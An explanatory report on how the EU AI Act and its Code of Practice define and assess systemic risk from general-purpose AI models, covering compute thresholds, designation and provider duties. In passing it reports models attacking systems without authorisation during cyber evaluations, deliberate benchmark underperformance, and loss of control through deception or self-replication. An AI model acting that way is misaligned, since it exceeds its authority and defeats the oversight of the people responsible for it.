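# How regulators assess systemic risks from general-purpose AI models with dangerous capabilities

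## What regulators mean by a systemic risk from an AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software, translating, analysing images and operating other programs. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Companies build these models into search engines, office software, coding tools and customer-service agents. Some of the models' useful abilities can also be used to do harm. For example, a model that is good at finding errors in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an intruder break in. An ability that could contribute to large-scale harm is called a dangerous capability.

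Governments have begun to require the companies behind the most capable models to assess these dangers and keep them under control. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out the most detailed procedure. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must carry out tests, adopt safeguards and submit reports that the Act does not require of other AI companies, so the meaning of that term determines who has these extra duties.

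The Act defines its terms in Article 3, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces in full. A general-purpose model is one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that other software can incorporate. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that integrates the model into an AI product is a downstream provider. For example, OpenAI is the provider of GPT-5, and a firm that sells recruitment software running on GPT-5 is a downstream provider.

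Within the EU, the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and according to Marcelin it alone can enforce the Act's rules on these models. Its powers began on 2 August 2026. National market surveillance authorities supervise most finished AI products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Office also handles products that a provider builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Many countries were slow to appoint their national authorities, and in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and the national authorities.

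### Why one model can do more harm than one product

A flaw in a general-purpose model may affect every product built on it, even if those products have different makers, different customers and nothing else in common. By contrast, a bad brake fitted by one car maker endangers only the people in and around that maker's cars. Downstream providers usually cannot repair a flaw in the model, because they did not train it and often cannot inspect it. Switching products may not avoid the flaw either, since an employer who replaces one recruitment tool with a competitor's may get the same model.

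Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare this to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. In their example, a consistent bias in a leading language model would appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. Models from different companies can fail together because they were trained on similar data. A social network's recommendation system can spread one model's bad output to millions of people. A police force can build a biased prediction into how it allocates patrols, so that the bias remains after the software is replaced. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to individual models, so the monoculture case is the easiest of these for the law to cover.

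Dangerous capabilities spread from a model to the products built on it, as flaws do. If a model can break into networks, a coding assistant built on it may be able to do so too, unless somebody has blocked the ability.

### The legal definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and Article 3(2) defines "risk" itself as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose an attack on a regional power grid would do €1 billion of damage and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of €1 million a year. If a new AI model makes the attack so easy that the chance rises to one in a hundred, the expected loss rises to €10 million a year, even though the attack would do the same damage. The Act requires only that probability and severity be combined in some way, which is useful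 because reliable figures are hard to find for an attack that has never happened.

The risk must then be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) explains that high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. This is a ranking and not a fixed standard. No list exists of things a model must be able to do. A model can have high-impact capabilities in January and lack them in December, with nothing in it changed, because better models have come out. (The Act also presumes these capabilities in a model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic steps, under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*.)

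The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable harm counts, a regulator need not wait for harm to occur. The reference to the market is odd, since a model that helped someone start an epidemic would be alarming for reasons other than trade. Hacker and colleagues trace the wording to the Act's legal basis, which is the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. On one reading they consider, the impact has to be economic, so an assault on people's dignity might not count. On the other, the "market" includes the legal order that governs it, including fundamental rights. They prefer the wider reading but concede that the wording does not settle the matter.

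Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through downstream providers to the people who use their products. A harm confined to one company's experimental tool does not qualify, even if it is severe for that company.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, because a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards might pose none. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the more loosely worded explanatory preamble, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant effect on the internal market. This would include a hugely popular model of middling ability, which the definition in Article 3(65) appears to exclude. The stricter definition ought to prevail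 because it is the operative law, and a recital only helps to interpret it.

### Two models put to the test

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security, here called "the Code", is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and the impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The Code lists six others as contributing characteristics.

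The first model can break into a company's network with no human help. It scans for weak points, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), gets in and moves from machine to machine. This ability is specific to the most advanced models, at least for now. *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Yong, 2026), describes frontier models as differing from earlier generations in their ability to find critical flaws, write working exploits and run multi-step operations autonomously.

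The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which oversees the stability of the EU's financial system, has also described how a model could affect the market. People who discover a flaw in widely used software often give its maker a standard period, usually 90 days, to repair it before they tell the public. That works when discoveries are rare. Advanced models could find so many serious flaws in a short time that banks would have to choose between leaving known flaws unrepaired and installing repairs without proper testing, which can itself bring systems down. Models can also write an exploit in minutes or hours, when it used to take experts days or weeks. Because banks depend on the same software and few suppliers, many of them could be in this position at once.

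A model that writes job advertisements might word the ones for engineering posts in a way that puts women off applying. This risk passes the value-chain test at least as easily as the hacking model's does, since the same wording would appear in every recruitment product that uses the model. The effect on the market is real but diffuse, because thousands of employers each lose a few good applicants and never find out. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet, because older and smaller models can also write slanted advertisements, and so can people.

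The six contributing characteristics pull the two cases further apart.

| Contributing characteristic | Automated network intrusion | Biased job advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent: the risk grows with what the model can do | Yes. A stronger model gets into better-defended networks | Weakly. A weaker model can write the same advertisement |
| Reach-dependent: the risk grows with the model's reach | Partly. A single group with access can do great damage | Strongly. Each new employer adds to the harm |
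| High velocity: harm can outpace the response | Yes | Mostly not. The effect builds up over years of hiring |
| Compounding or cascading: one harm sets off others | Yes. A flaw in shared software exposes many firms | Possibly. Fewer applicants now may mean fewer senior women later |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Often. Nobody can un-steal data | Partly. The provider can correct the model but cannot give people back the jobs they missed |
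| Asymmetric impact: a few actors or events cause outsized harm | Yes. A handful of attackers can disrupt thousands of firms | Arguable. There is no attacker, though one provider's training choices affect every user |

The Code sets no score or minimum number for these, so a provider has to weigh them. Two sensible people could fill in some of the boxes differently, especially the last one for job advertisements.

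### Where the risk comes from, and the four risks every provider must consider

The Code also sorts the sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), and affordances and other contextual features (what its configuration and surroundings make possible). The Future of Life Institute's copy lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 items in the third group. The capabilities include offensive cyber skill, long-range planning and the use of tools. The propensities include discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The third group includes access to tools and computing power, the amount of human oversight and the ease of removing safeguards.

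The hacking model's capability is its skill at breaking into systems. If it runs on an isolated computer and a person approves each command, that skill can do little damage. The risk is far greater if a thousand copies run with internet access and no supervision, even though the capability is the same. Propensity also matters, because a model may attack something nobody told it to attack, and a test that measured only skill would miss this. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that advanced models targeted other organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

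Providers who sign the Code must look for systemic risks of their own accord, but for four "specified" risks they have no choice. They must treat these as systemic risks and analyse them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to bring about an attack or an accident. The Code includes making such weapons much easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use, and making their effects much worse.
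- Loss of control, where people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or turn it off. Deception, self-replication and the pursuit of power are among the possible causes.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Automating the search for flaws or the writing of exploits counts.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual.

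For weapons and cyber offence, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which is relative to what attackers could do before. A model would meet this description if it turned a novice into a competent intruder, but not if it only repeated what is already in a network security textbook.

Biased job advertisements are not among the four risks, but they could still count as a systemic risk. Signatories to the Code must also compile a wider list of possible systemic risks, and the Code's examples for that list include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The provider decides whether a risk on that list meets the three essential tests.

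### Banks and platforms

The term "systemic risk" is much older than the AI Act. In finance it goes back to the study of bank runs, where one bank's failure leaves others unpaid, frightens depositors elsewhere and brings down banks that had been sound. One of the most cited definitions, which Hacker and colleagues take from Kaufman and Scott, is the risk of a breakdown in an entire system, as opposed to its individual parts. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, similarly defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the real economy and the internal market. It adds that every type of financial intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". A small clearing house can be more systemically important than a large bank if enough other firms depend on it.

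The second use is in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law lists systemic risks without defining the term. Hacker and colleagues summarise the list as illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The list explicitly mentions discrimination. A platform with enough users must assess these risks even if they are not new and less advanced platforms could also cause them.

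The AI Act combines elements of the financial rule and the platform law. Like the financial rule, it refers to the internal market and to harm that spreads. Like the platform law, it has companies assess their own risks, and it protects several of the same interests. The AI Act and the platform law both consider severity and probability together. However, harm on a platform spreads from user to user, whereas in the AI Act it spreads down the value chain, from the model to the products people build on it.

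An assessment under the AI Act examines one model at a time rather than the whole system, whereas a financial supervisor studies how institutions depend on one another and may worry about a group of banks even if each looks healthy. The Code does a little to address this by listing interactions with other AI models as a source of risk, but a provider knows little about its competitors' models and cannot test how they would all behave in a crisis. The AI Act's drafters also added a requirement, found in neither older law, that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

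Financial supervisors applied their own concept of systemic risk to AI in the summer of 2026. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board announced that it had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The European Central Bank told the large banks it supervises to produce plans for strengthening their defences by 31 October. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" (quoted by Martin).

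These demands fall on the banks that might be attacked, while those of the AI Act fall on the company that made the model. The two regimes also identify models differently. In its warning, the European Systemic Risk Board counts an advanced general-purpose model as "frontier" if it can materially affect cyber attack or defence, so a model does not lose that status merely because a rival releases a better one.

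### Only the frontier, or wider social harms too?

The sharpest disagreement about the definition concerns the word "specific". In a statement published with the final text and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code wrote that they had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. They argued that the core of the legal definition is a risk specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models, so a risk that ordinary models also pose falls outside it. They were also worried by estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to declare that it would apply the obligations only to risks specific to the frontier.

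The case for a wider meaning starts with the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists offensive cyber capabilities, weapons and self-replicating models, but also harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which predates the Code, followed this wider reading. It divided the Act's systemic risks into four categories for study participants, one of which was "harmful bias and discrimination". The Code's four specified risks leave out that category and include loss of control as a separate risk.

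Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of "specific". Under the narrowest, a risk counts only if its whole category is unique to the most advanced models. Even the Code's central examples would then be excluded, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under the broadest, a risk counts if it comes from something advanced models can do, even if lesser models can do it too, such as writing text. Biased advertisements would then qualify easily. But the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and computing power, which makes little sense if ordinary text-writing is one of them.

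A risk is specific to the most advanced models if they make it significantly more likely or more severe than less advanced models do. In the invented example of the power grid, the model that raised the expected loss from €1 million to €10 million would pose a risk specific to its capabilities, even though grid attacks are not new. If an older model had already raised the expected loss to €10 million, the newer one would add nothing, and the risk would not count as systemic however large it was. Hacker and colleagues think this is the best reading of the current law. It also fits the recital, in which systemic risks increase with model capabilities.

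They also think the law is mistaken. Image generators well behind the frontier have produced sexualised fake pictures of real people on a large scale, and using a less advanced model does not lessen the harm to victims. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though the same people go on using it and the danger stays the same. They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which providers must carry out the full set of duties, which the Act treats as a single question. The law could define systemic risk broadly and openly limit the full duties to certain providers, in order to spare small companies or to concentrate enforcement where it does most good.

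The two camps disagree less about what the present text means than about whether it is wise. The chairs have the stronger legal argument, but Hacker and colleagues have a strong point about the label, since a harm does not become less systemic just because many models can cause it. Under a narrow definition, other rules still cover some of these harms. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems used in recruitment, and the Digital Services Act covers discrimination on the largest platforms. However, the provider of the underlying model may have no duty to look for such harms.

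The European Commission's August 2026 notice on enforcement lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as examples of the large-scale harm that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission has therefore not taken the narrowest position, and a provider that examined only those four risks would risk failing to meet its obligations.

Bias could become a systemic risk as models improve, even if regulators compare a model's level of risk with that of older software. When a model drafts a job advertisement today, a person can read and correct it. A more capable model might write the advertisement, screen and interview the applicants, and choose whom to hire, for thousands of employers at once and with nobody checking. If this made discrimination much more likely or more severe than older software does, the risk would be specific to the model's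 advanced capabilities, and its provider would have to treat it as seriously as the risk of a cyberattack.

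## How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model comes under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 52 covers the procedure, including when a company must notify the Commission and how it can object.

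Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the extra duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, without any decision by the Commission. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The model must first be general-purpose. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic steps and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model is therefore normally outside the rules, however much computing power went into it. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a large program that only transcribes speech produces text but is not general-purpose, because it does a single job.

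The Act leaves the Commission to choose benchmarks (standard tests) and other indicators of high-impact capabilities. Until it does, the most concrete criterion is the amount of computation used to train the model, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observed.

### Estimating training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities applies above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is ten million billion billion steps.

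A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. For many language models the guidelines offer this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

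Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the presumption applies. (Meta released the model in 2024, and providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.)

Now take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

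6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This is 60% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. It would apply if the provider later trained the model on another 7 trillion tokens, because under the guidelines, anything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins counts as work on the same model.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total parameter count would give too high a figure. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, with 50% of it achieved), 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in about 23 days.

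Providers need only believe, in their best judgement, that their estimates are accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in good faith when the true figure is slightly above 10<sup>25</sup>.

### What counts as training

The guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and give several examples.

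| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
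| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers | No |

Leaving out the parent model's compute matters because of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model that is very good at finding software flaws, then 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to make a smaller copy, including the compute for generating private training examples. The copy may have much of the parent's skill, but the presumption applies only to the parent.

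The computation a model uses while answering does not count either, since the Act measures only the computation used in training. It is left out even though a model that spends an hour on a piece of code may find flaws it would miss in ten seconds.

### Notifying the Commission

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Companies reserve computing power well before they start training, so under the guidelines, they should estimate the model's training compute before the main run. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they must notify the Commission then. A company planning a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must therefore do so before anyone can test whether the model can break into a network. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company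 must track the model's compute throughout its life.

The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at it.

A model trained with less compute than the threshold, such as 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, could still match the best models at hacking or at everything. Under the wording of Article 51, it would then have high-impact capabilities and its provider would have the extra duties. But until the Commission adopts other triggers, the guidelines require notification only when a provider passes the compute threshold or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider would therefore not have to notify anyone, and the Commission would have to find the model itself.

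### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not finished. The burden of proof is on the provider, and under the guidelines its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

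A company that trained an inefficient model with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might well succeed if its scores were far behind those of the leaders. The maker of the hacking model from the previous section would find this harder. The guidelines rule out the argument that the model poses no risk in practice because its filters block every request to attack a network. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties.

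A court might still agree with Hacker and colleagues that near-perfect safeguards can remove the systemic risk, because Article 52 refers to a model's "specific characteristics" and built-in safeguards may be among them. But the Commission's reading is more practical, because a company that could escape the rules by asserting that its safeguards work would also escape the duty to test them.

The provider must comply while it waits for an answer. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission then rejects the arguments, it confirms that the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves misleading.

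A model may also fall behind the most advanced models years after its provider notified the Commission. Article 52 has no express procedure for removing it from the rules at that point. The provider presents its arguments against classification with the notification, and the article allows later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated.

### Designation and the public list

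The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk in two situations. The simpler one is when the provider should have notified the Commission and did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it.

The other power reaches models that did not trigger the presumption. The Commission can use it on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and it must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

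- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
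- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, and the only threshold it sets is 10,000 business users. The European Commission has explained that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for the hacking model. If two models can explain an attack equally well, the one that can also run commands and correct its own mistakes is much more useful to an intruder.

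Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, but it does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. The panel was operating by November 2026, when Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on a meeting that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attended.

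If the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider must comply with the systemic-risk rules as soon as it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* includes an address for provider notifications but lists no models. Outsiders therefore have no official way to see which companies have notified the Commission, or which have persuaded it to exempt a model.

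### When somebody else changes the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to train it further on some 5 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> if it does not. One practical reason for wanting the public list is that it would show which of these applies.

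A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, this is because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect the risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

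The test's weakness is that a dangerous modification can take little compute. Suppose a firm trains Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens of worked hacking exercises. By the same formula, this takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly one five-hundredth of the amount that would make the firm a provider. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. Because the test is only indicative, the European Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed the systemic risk. However, its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold, and a firm that had relied on this would have a good counterargument.

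### A threshold from 2023

*Training Compute Thresholds* found that, as of July 2024, only one model available in the EU was officially reported to have passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models had passed the threshold by April 2025, and forecast a cumulative total of between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

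These estimates count models, not supervised companies. One company may release several large models, some models never reach the EU market, and providers can contest the presumption. Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs had in mind.

The Act's compute threshold is fixed, but its legal definition shifts as the most advanced models improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out in its criticism of the Act that training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that multiplies it by 100 in a little over three years. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If that is right, the Act now presumes that a model is among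 the most advanced even if it was trained with only about 1% of the compute used for the leading models.

This is a strong argument for raising the threshold. A low threshold also takes up smaller companies' time and money, and it spreads the AI Office's attention over models nobody is especially worried about.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by rank, so the case for raising the compute threshold is stronger than the case for lowering it. The argument for lowering it is that training methods improve, so 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. If a certain level of skill at breaking into networks is dangerous, a threshold meant to catch that skill should fall as the compute needed to reach it falls. This argument relies on a fixed level of skill rather than rank, so those who want to keep the threshold low are really objecting to the legal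 definition. The Act requires the Commission to take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware when it adjusts the threshold, but doesn't specify the direction.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. According to the *General FAQ*, the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary". In earlier guidance, the Commission suggested it might change the number, add further thresholds, or both. Bertuzzi found in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's page on the obligations describes the threshold as "currently under review".

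### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

Raising the compute threshold would not fix the other problems with using compute as a measure. Distillation and careful selection of training data can produce a capable model with little compute, and a company can also use a lot of compute to train a mediocre one. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) concludes that policies relying only on compute may fail to control the spread of risky models. It adds that most well-known commercial developers do not disclose their training compute, so the public figures for their models are outside estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical way to check what companies report to regulators, or whether they have reported every training run.

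The best argument for using compute is that a company can calculate it before the model exists. Hacking skill can be tested only once there is a model, by which time the company has spent the money and may be preparing a release. Compute is also a single number that every provider can work out in much the same way. The guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present.

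That is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but a weaker reason to treat a model below the threshold as safe. The Act does not assume such models are safe, since the Commission can still designate one, provided somebody notices it.

An alternative is to measure capabilities directly. In September 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of outside experts to work on this and related questions. In October 2025 it published six reports, which the European Commission (2025) lists among its sources for putting the Act into practice. The reports also cover compute thresholds and, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

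Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a method for identifying high-impact capabilities. An evaluator tests many models on varied benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and principal components analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures this shared ability. The authority then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

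In a simplified example with invented numbers, the weights are 0.5 for science, 0.3 for mathematics and 0.2 for programming. A model that scores 80, 70 and 60 gets (0.5 × 80) + (0.3 × 70) + (0.2 × 60) = 73. If the reference model's score is 70, the new model exceeds the threshold, regardless of its training compute.

This fits the Act's definition much better than a fixed compute threshold and would catch a distilled model, but it has its own problems. Tests become too easy, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the method every six months and having a group of experts oversee the choice of benchmarks. Companies may make a model underperform to stay below the threshold, and the study discusses ways to prevent this. Choosing the reference model remains a legal and political decision, which the study leaves to the authority. A score for general ability can also miss a model that is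 mediocre at most tasks but excellent at a dangerous one.

### ESM3, a specialised model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design treatments and vaccines. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it could also help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the AI Act would apply.

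The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. The smallest version is free to download, so its developer cannot control who uses it. The researchers based their judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access, remain significant, and that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much to real-world risk. The evidence justifies a proper assessment of ESM3 but does not establish that the model is dangerous.

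Nothing in the AI Act clearly requires that assessment. ESM3 produces proteins and not human language, so it fails the guidelines' usual test for a general-purpose model. It is also well below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the smallest version, but this looks like a mistake. They also report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and that the training data came to 771 billion tokens, and the formula then gives:

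6 × (1.4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (771 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

The larger figure probably belongs to the biggest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Unless the developers trained the small, free version with more than 15 passes through the same data, it is below even the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold for general-purpose models. The version that worries the researchers most is therefore further from being covered by the rules than they suggest.

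The Act itself is less clear than the guidelines. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, and ESM3 has both. ESM3 does many different tasks, though all of them concern proteins. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that some biological models can qualify. It also refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models rather than with models that write text.

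Qureshi and colleagues therefore suggest that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51. They would also like it to revise the guidelines, for example by accepting models that do a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. The Commission could do both without new legislation, although a provider could challenge the broader reading in court. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate any dangerous model, general-purpose or not, would be legally more secure but slower. They also raise the possibility of adding biological models to the EU's export controls, which would limit their spread abroad but not stop someone inside the EU from misusing them.

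## How the provider must identify and analyse the risks

When a model comes under the systemic-risk rules, its provider assesses the risks first, and the AI Office reviews the result. The provider has the model before anyone else does and knows what went into its training. But it also loses money if the assessment delays a release, so much of the procedure is meant to stop it from testing the model too leniently.

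Article 55(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives providers four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it
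- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

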